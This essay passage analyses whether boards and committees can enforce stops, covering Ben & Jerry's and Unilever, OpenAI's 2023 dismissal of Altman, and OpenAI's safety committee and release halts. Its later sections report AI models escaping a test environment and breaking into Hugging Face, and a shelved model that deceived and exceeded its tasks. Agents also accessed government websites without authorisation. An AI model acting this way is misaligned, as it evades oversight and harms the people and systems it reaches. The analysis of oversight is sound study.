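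The merger agreement also barred Unilever from preventing the board from fulfilling its obligations, so Unilever may not have been entitled to make the transfer. No court ruled on this, because the two sides settled in December 2022 without restoring the stop. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and to pay $5 million to human-rights organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent.

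The directors had given more than 17 months' notice, which left Unilever ample time to act while the ice cream was still on sale. Delay therefore helped the owner, whereas at Davis-Besse it helped the regulator, because the reactor was already off when the regulator refused to let it restart. Unilever also made its reversal hard to undo, because later boards would have no licence to withhold from Zinger. Demolition made Germany's nuclear exit hard to undo in a similar way.

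### A term limit that had already expired

The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and four statements about the war in Gaza. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found Unilever's refusal of the first donations reasonable. The directors also allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, to fix the board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." They say Unilever later forced Stever out for cooperating with them, but Unilever says he resigned voluntarily.

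In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. Within ten days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws so that no independent director could serve more than nine years, counting years already served. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, immediately became ineligible, as did Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. Magnum required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained were linked to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

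The clause against removing directors had not changed. Magnum says it removed nobody and lawfully amended the rules on who may serve. The directors reply that disqualifying them amounts to removing them, and that the agreement set no maximum term. Soiefer had said that nobody could run out the clock, but the bylaws now set a term limit that the disqualified directors had already exceeded.

Magnum says its aim is good governance. It also accuses Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). She had sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026. If the accusations are true, an owner might have wanted her gone whatever she thought about Israel, but they would not justify a rule that also disqualified Henderson and Dodson. Magnum did not need to remove anyone to reverse the 2021 decision,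 because Unilever had already reversed it three years earlier. The new bylaws prevented the same directors from making further decisions of that kind.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He held that neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. The merger agreement's exhaustive list of the board's powers did not include a right to sue for the company (Inklebarger (2026), *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments continue. As Magnum pointed out, the judge decided only whether these claims could proceed.

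Schelling argued that a promise is easier to believe if someone can sue over it. The merger agreement made the directors custodians of the brand, but on Castel's reading it left them unable to sue on the company's behalf. They can probably defend their own seats more easily than the decisions they made as directors.

Delay also hurts the Ben & Jerry's directors, because they are suing from outside the board and their replacements can make decisions in the meantime. Early in 2026 the directors asked for an injunction to stop Magnum appointing a new board. Five days after Castel's ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen says Magnum added the new directors improperly. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), a company spokeswoman says the appointments follow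 the merger agreement. Lisa Cook, by contrast, kept her vote at the Federal Reserve while she fought her dismissal.

### Owners who did not make the promise

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers explained in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988) why a change of owner can endanger a promise. Companies rely on many unwritten promises, for example that loyal staff will keep their jobs in a bad year. Shareholders benefit from hiring managers who will honour such promises, because staff then work harder or accept lower pay. When the promises fall due, shareholders would gain from breaking them, but the managers refuse. A bidder can profit by buying the company and replacing those managers.

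Suppose a company is worth 100 under managers who will keep a promise costing 15, and 115 under managers who will break it. A bidder can pay 110 and still gain 5. The old shareholders gain 10 and the staff lose 15, so the takeover creates no net value. It may also destroy value, because staff elsewhere who see it will stop relying on such promises. This is another case of time inconsistency, in which the takeover lets the company escape its earlier promise.

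Critics doubt that this explains much of what bidders pay. In a 1990 study, Joshua Rosett compared union contracts before and after takeovers and found that workers' losses were only a few per cent of shareholders' gains. Shleifer and Summers had relied heavily on a single case, Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA. Some of the broken promises may also have been wasteful, such as generous pay that managers granted to avoid disputes. A bidder who plans to keep the company also needs its staff and suppliers to trust the new management. And people who fear a takeover can ask for the promise in writing.

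The written promise to Ben & Jerry's was not enough, but the theory fits the case only in part. Unilever both made the promise and reversed the directors' decision, so the reversal did not require a new owner. The removal of the directors fits better because it came within days of the spin-off, although ter Kulve was involved under both owners. Fried and Reiter suggest that Magnum may have been freer to act because it is less prominent than Unilever. In the model of removal costs, K is lower for an owner with less reputation to lose, so selling a company can weaken its promises even if the contract passes to the buyer intact.

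### Can a protected board do too much?

Fried and Reiter call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. The usual criticism is that these directors will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter add that these directors may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss them, and benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to measure, so nobody can design pay that rewards it. These directors may therefore harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

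Fried and Reiter count Ben & Jerry's as one example and OpenAI's board in November 2023 as the other. They prefer Anthropic's supermajority override, which they expect to restrain guardians mostly without anyone using it. Fried told Gioino that guardians would "back off" if investors strongly disliked their plans, much as Lohmann's central banker does. Fried and Reiter accept that this also makes guardians less able to protect the public.

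Unilever's investors did lose money, but it is hard to say how much of the loss the directors caused. Fried and Reiter cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value in July 2021. Unilever published disappointing results in the same few days, and the news report they cite has a headline attributing the trouble to rising commodity prices. They also mention the chief executive's resignation, but the Reuters headline they cite links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The states' divestments came to less than 1 per cent of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion.

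The directors also harmed their own cause less than "the opposite of their mission" suggests. If they had done nothing, Zinger would presumably have renewed his licence and kept selling. They did lose the chance to refuse a later renewal, when the refusal might have held, but mostly the stop just failed. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have misjudged their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. A decider who cares more about taking a stand will order a stop even when it is almost certain to fail.

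The sample is tiny. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such guardians, and investors could remove them at one of the three. If the true chance of a failure like these were one in three, the other two would still both fail one time in nine. Fried and Reiter reasonably leave out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies have missions close to investors' interests, but this leaves almost nothing to compare. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts he describes, though he does not say which side engaged him. His disclosure is a reason to check his account against the directors' filings, which differ from it mainly over whether the decision was within the board's mandate.

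Fried and Reiter argue that it was not, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and farming, and its articles called that mission "nonpartisan". If they are right, the trouble came partly from a vague mandate. A board guarding against a physical danger could avoid that problem by tying its power to specified tests. Investors may also fear an explosion or a dangerous AI model, which would raise h, the benefit they expect from stopping. Unilever's investors had little reason to expect any benefit from withdrawing ice cream from sale. The bypass carries over more easily to other industries, because an owner who controls the assets can transfer a reactor or a model as well as a brand.

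The directors of Ben & Jerry's had enough power to announce a stop and expose Unilever to the reaction, but not enough to carry it out. More power might have let them make the stop hold, at a high cost to investors, while less might have spared both sides the fight. Letting a supermajority of shareholders override the board would have settled the matter quickly in Unilever's favour, since Unilever owned all the shares and could have dismissed the directors immediately. Such an override protects a board only where the shares are spread among owners who disagree.

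## OpenAI, November 2023: a board that dismissed the chief executive and was itself replaced

The directors of Ben & Jerry's could announce a decision but needed Unilever's managers to carry it out. By contrast, the board of OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, formally controlled the whole company. On Friday 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

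### Full control on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could give stakes to investors and staff. OpenAI (2019) said that the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary and put the mission ahead of returns. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

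Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that they might lose some or all of their stake to the mission. Fried and Reiter reproduce the notice to investors, which advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". They found that the board owed investors no duty to avoid harming them. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the subsidiary but had no say in who sat on the board.

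### Five days in November

The board had six members on the Friday morning. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and told him at noon on a video call. They also removed Brockman from the board. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day.

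OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the public did.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that within 24 hours the company had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, The American Bazaar reported. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take him back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

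On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The four directors told staff that they stood by the dismissal as the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to lead a new research team.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The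 CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. According to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023), Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the new board, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers would join him. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

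### A quarrel about trust

The board dismissed the chief executive but did not halt the training or release of any model. The episode is still relevant to pause commitments because a board that did order a halt would rely on the same legal powers and the same staff.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous directors, and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him.

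This finding calls for some caution because the directors who oversaw the review owed their seats to Altman's return. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. But the summary also partly supports the old board, concluding that its public statement had described its reasons accurately.

Testimony in 2026 mostly supports the review. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but several people involved in Altman's firing testified under oath at the trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty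 and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected that description.

Sutskever testified about a report he had written for the other directors, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote.

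Safety did play a part in the dismissal, though indirectly. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Piedmont Exedra also reported her view that the nonprofit structure needed managers to keep the board informed. A board that cannot rely on what managers tell it may not know when a stop is needed, even if no particular product worries it yet. The nuclear regulator had the same difficulty at Davis-Besse.

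Fried and Reiter go further and attribute the dismissal at least partly to a belief that Altman was acting unsafely. They rely largely on press reports, many from the first days, when the directors said very little. They also concede that the directors may simply have disliked him. The review and the sworn testimony are better evidence, and the main reason given in both is a loss of trust.

### How staff and supplier could leave together

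After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the four board seats, so nobody could outvote them. They could have refused to resign and kept legal control of whatever remained of OpenAI.

That might have been very little. OpenAI needed skilled researchers and enormous computing power, and the computing power came from Microsoft. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) cites Altman's earlier remark that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that it would not "just disappear" if OpenAI imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

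The employees and Microsoft would each have had a weaker threat without the other. Employees who left for a new start-up would have had to find computers and rebuild their models, while Microsoft alone would have had the models but few people who knew how to improve them. Together they could continue the work almost where it had stopped, so this was a case of bypassing a stop, the last of the four ways to defeat one.

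The director who said that destroying OpenAI might serve the mission was right only if the work would end with the company. If the board had held out after Microsoft offered jobs to all the staff, the work would probably have moved to a company that answers to shareholders. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the staff letter for this reason. She testified that she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety, according to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms.

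Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive was preparing to buy shares from them in a sale that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the dismissal, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing down their own stakes to zero.

An example with invented figures shows how the job offer and the shares worked together. Suppose an employee's shares are worth 4(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the staff who leave. If the best job she could find by herself is worth 1 more to her than staying without shares, she leaves only once more than three-quarters of her colleagues have gone. Now suppose Microsoft offers to hire everyone to continue the same work together, and she values this at 3. She will leave if she expects more than a quarter to go, and she has reason to expect far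 more because nine in ten have signed a letter. If the collapse of the share sale has already cut the value of her shares from 4 to 2.5, she will leave whatever the others do.

She would still rather have Altman back and shares worth 4, so she signs. She loses nothing by signing if the board gives way, and very little if it doesn't.

OpenAI's investors had no vote, so the removal cost K was close to infinite by legal means. But staff could threaten to leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving easy. The threat succeeded before anyone had to carry it out. A week later, Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer (Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). The chance q that a new board would reverse the decision was close to 1, because the staff's return to work depended on it.

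The directors had the most control over h, the benefit that staff and Microsoft expected from letting the decision stand, but did almost nothing to raise it. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear explanation of their reasons from them, and called the affair "amateur city". Yet the directors had a detailed case in Sutskever's 52-page memo, which he had sent only to the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

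The board also had a potential ally in Murati. In recorded testimony, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). But by Monday she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The staff never heard the case against him from an executive they knew. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

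Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, and he was the first to change sides. The independent directors held no equity, while his holdings were worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Calcalist. He testified that without his reversal "the company would be destroyed". His equity may have influenced him, but someone who worked with the staff every day could easily have had the same fear even with no equity.

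### Would money beat any mission board?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for the way public companies gradually abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution feel little responsibility for it and sell. Managers who foresee such a bid may start polluting first, to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

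*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to OpenAI, but attributes the pressure to different people. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, then paid its staff and its main supplier partly in equity. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by leaving. On this account, the board had guarded against the wrong group and had little choice but to give way.

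If that is right, the remedy has to change how the company pays people, since a new legal form would not help much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares when the company meets safety goals. But somebody has to measure safety, and shares that staff receive after three years are a weak incentive to avoid harm that may come decades later. Another option is low-interest debt that converts to equity if the company abandons its mission. The company could use the loans to pay staff and suppliers in cash, and the conversion would dilute existing shareholders if they forced a change of course. The difficulty is finding lenders who will accept low returns on the amounts AI developers need.

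The argument explains well why the threat was so powerful, but less well why nine in ten employees made it. Campbell signed out of concern for safety, others may have liked Altman, and staff had heard almost no reason to think the board was right. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI.

The board's own mistakes are another possible explanation. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They did not foresee that the decision would destabilise the company. A better-prepared board could have secured Murati's support first, published a summary of its evidence and had a chief executive ready who did not need to ask for that evidence.

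Preparation could also have backfired, though, because anyone the board consulted might have warned Altman. Microsoft would have been the hardest to consult. The directors needed its cooperation, but it had the most money at risk and could have begun organising against them before the vote. They might reasonably have preferred surprise. Their worse mistake was having so little to say after the dismissal, when secrecy no longer protected them.

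### When protected directors are the problem

Fried and Reiter regard OpenAI as the second failure like the one they found at Ben & Jerry's. By their account, the directors nearly wiped out the investors. They also say the directors damaged their own cause, because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. They doubt that directors whom investors could replace would have caused such a crisis, and they think the danger remains because the nonprofit kept control when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

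The investors' money was in real danger, but only briefly. The share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion within three months, and by May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion. The dismissal put their money at risk only when the staff threatened to leave, and many employees might have done the same if an ordinary board had dismissed Altman with as little explanation.

The damage to the mission is harder to judge. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team that was working on how to control very powerful AI. But Campbell had also seen OpenAI become more commercial over several years, so some of these changes might have happened without the dismissal.

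OpenAI also does not fit well into Fried and Reiter's classification. They call its directors "fully insulated" because investors could not dismiss them. That insulation gave the directors formal authority but very little else, and most of them lost their seats within five days. Courthouse News reports that the jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new board members, although Microsoft had no right to appoint any.

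### What would tell the explanations apart

If money decided the outcome, employees with large shareholdings should have signed the letter sooner and in greater numbers than those with small ones. Comparing signers with non-signers would show little, because only about 70 people did not sign. The order in which people signed would be more useful, especially whether most signed only after Microsoft had offered them jobs.

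Microsoft's preparations are some evidence for the argument about money. It had a subsidiary ready within a day, before it could have learned much about the board's case. But a company can prepare for a mass departure without wanting one, and that Friday Nadella had publicly backed the partnership under Murati. Records of his exchanges with the directors that weekend would show whether better reasons could have kept Microsoft neutral.

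The best test of whether the board lost because of poor preparation or because of the staff's financial interests would be another dismissal at a company where staff hold equally valuable shares, by a board that publishes its evidence and has a respected successor in place. If the staff still forced the board out, it would be hard to blame poor preparation. If the staff stayed, that would suggest a well-prepared board can overcome their financial interests.

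Fried and Reiter's claim needs a comparison with ordinary boards, which also dismiss chief executives and sometimes do it badly. It also depends on whether the directors were right about Altman, which the unpublished WilmerHale report might help to settle. If he misled them as seriously as they believed, they were doing the job the structure gave them, however badly they did it.

An order to halt a dangerous model might also divide the staff in a way Altman's dismissal did not. Many employees could examine the evidence of danger themselves, whereas few could check what Altman had told the board. But a halt of several months would still threaten the value of their shares, and a rival could still offer them all jobs.

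## OpenAI, 2025–2026: a committee that can halt releases, and a release that was shelved

In 2024, the year after Altman's return, OpenAI planned a restructuring under which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, both supervise charities and could have opposed it. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) notes that Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware's charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Under pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and accepted a list of conditions. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025.

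The business became a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove any of them.

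### What the committee may halt

A memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI describes the powers of the Safety and Security Committee on the foundation's board. The committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. On safety and security questions, committee members and company directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

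The memorandum does not expressly mention halting model training. The approval right may cover training, since the committee oversees "model development and deployment", but the contract is not public. The 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is not public either, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit of the agreements by lawyers at two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring.

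The power to halt releases does little to prevent harm that a model causes before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had on 27 June linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". This is a rare record of someone considering a stop and not ordering it. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard of the earlier warning signs.

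### Who could remove the committee or change its powers

The memorandum names only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer. In September 2024, when the board defined the committee's authority, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. D'Angelo was already on the board in 2023.

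The memorandum does not specify who may remove a committee member. A board can normally change the membership of its own committees, so the foundation's other directors presumably hold this power. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but replacing its members would not change that authority. Delaware requires notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover removing the chair.

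The committee's powers have no expiry date. The memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The attorney general is like the third person in Schelling's example, who holds the buyer's bet and can release him from it. Because the attorney general is elected and would have to publicly defend letting OpenAI out of the memorandum, this is less likely to happen quietly.

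The foundation's control of the company is easier to end than the memorandum. It lasts only while the foundation holds its special shares, which the foundation's board may give up. The board must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially weakens those shares. The attorney general has no express veto, but three weeks is long enough to go to court or start a public argument.

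### How a release decision is made

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's responsible scaling policy. It covers three capabilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

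Staff first test the model and report on its capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then reviews the safeguards and recommends release, further testing or stronger protection. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. In practice, Altman or someone he designates makes the decision, according to Stokel-Walker. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and, under the memorandum, can halt a release that both Altman and the advisory group support.

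To use that power well, the committee needs to know what the tests found. Kolter is entitled to everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive on safety and security. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. It also depends on the company's employees to produce the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). The nuclear regulator at Davis-Besse had more legal power than this committee, but FirstEnergy still misled it about the state of the reactor lid.

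### The clause about rivals

The framework has an escape clause under which OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

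These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to keep up with competitors, and the public announcement would let outsiders see that OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, and they become easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get weaker. If a dangerous system is already available with almost no protection, releasing another adds less to the total risk, and OpenAI's safeguards need to be only slightly better than the rival's. The committee could still halt the release, because its power does not depend on the framework's thresholds.

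### When a model reached the highest threshold

If a model is Critical in any of the three capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version did not specify any, and said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became that capable.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), disclosing that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also described stricter isolation and monitoring and promised to revise the framework. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as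 much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. GPT-6 Astra went on sale that month.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. OpenAI can reply that the rule requires it to specify the safeguards, and that it did so in August and September. Both points are fair, but the second exposes a weakness in the rule. The halt lasts until OpenAI has written a standard, and the people writing it work for a company that is waiting to release the model. Kydland and Prescott's problem arises here because OpenAI didn't settle the details of its promise until keeping it meant delaying a release.

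OpenAI had also published a separate framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said the older document was still "the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework leaves out the rule on halting development, so California's penalties for breaking the framework do not protect that rule.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But tests also found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It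 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI did not say who made the decision. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns the company's researchers had raised. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would have had the final say. Press accounts do not mention the Safety and Security Committee, though it may have discussed the model privately.

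Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with what management was already saying and doing. Altman had already joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

The delay had a commercial cost, but OpenAI has not published a figure. Jackson (2026) observed in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI kept much of its investment because it planned to build later versions on the same base model. GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model made unsanctioned attacks in simulations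 more often than earlier OpenAI models.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). That was five to nine weeks after the cancellation. Customers waited at most two months past the planned October release for a successor, and possibly only a few weeks.

### What this stop proves

OpenAI did not reverse its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. This is some evidence that its management will accept embarrassment and lost business when a model performs badly on safety tests. Jackson gives the company "a fair bit of credit" for this. He expects cynics to call the announcement an advertisement for the model's power, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to such news.

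The episode is almost no evidence of what would happen to a stop that Altman or the investors opposed. In the model of removal costs, a stop fails only if q(C − h) exceeds K. Suppose, with invented figures, that an eight-week delay costs 0.5 a week, so C is 4, and that management values avoiding another Hugging Face incident at 5, so h is 5. Management then gains 1 by stopping, and the stop survives even if K is zero. If the halt lasted 30 weeks, C would be 15, and with q at 0.8 the principals would gain 8 by removing whoever ordered it, so only in a case like this would the committee's legal protection matter.

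The stop would have held whether the committee was strong or weak, so it isn't evidence for either. Someone who thought in August that the committee had a 30 per cent chance of prevailing against Altman should therefore have thought about the same in December.

The committee could have influenced the decision without acting. Managers who expect it to halt a release may cancel the release themselves, much as Lohmann's central banker would. Its absence from the press accounts is therefore not evidence that it is powerless. Internal records would be much more informative if they showed whether managers had considered a release and expected the committee to object.

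The best public evidence about the committee is older testimony from Kolter. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. The committee used its authority in these cases, and the 2023 board left no comparable record.

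But Not For Private Gain's account of Kolter's testimony does not specify which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what the delays cost. Managers who accept short delays may still resist a long one, as NASA's history of launch delays showed. If the committee expected resistance, it might also have asked only for delays it knew the company would accept.

### Stronger than the plan, weaker than the original

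Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little real control over the business. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

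Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but the comparison is with OpenAI's original structure, not the 2024 plan. The committee has less authority on paper than the 2023 board had, but it is backed by a signed agreement that a state official can enforce in court, which is a real improvement. If the company released a model the committee had halted, the attorney general could sue. But a court could not make OpenAI's researchers stay if they threatened to leave for a rival, as they did in 2023.

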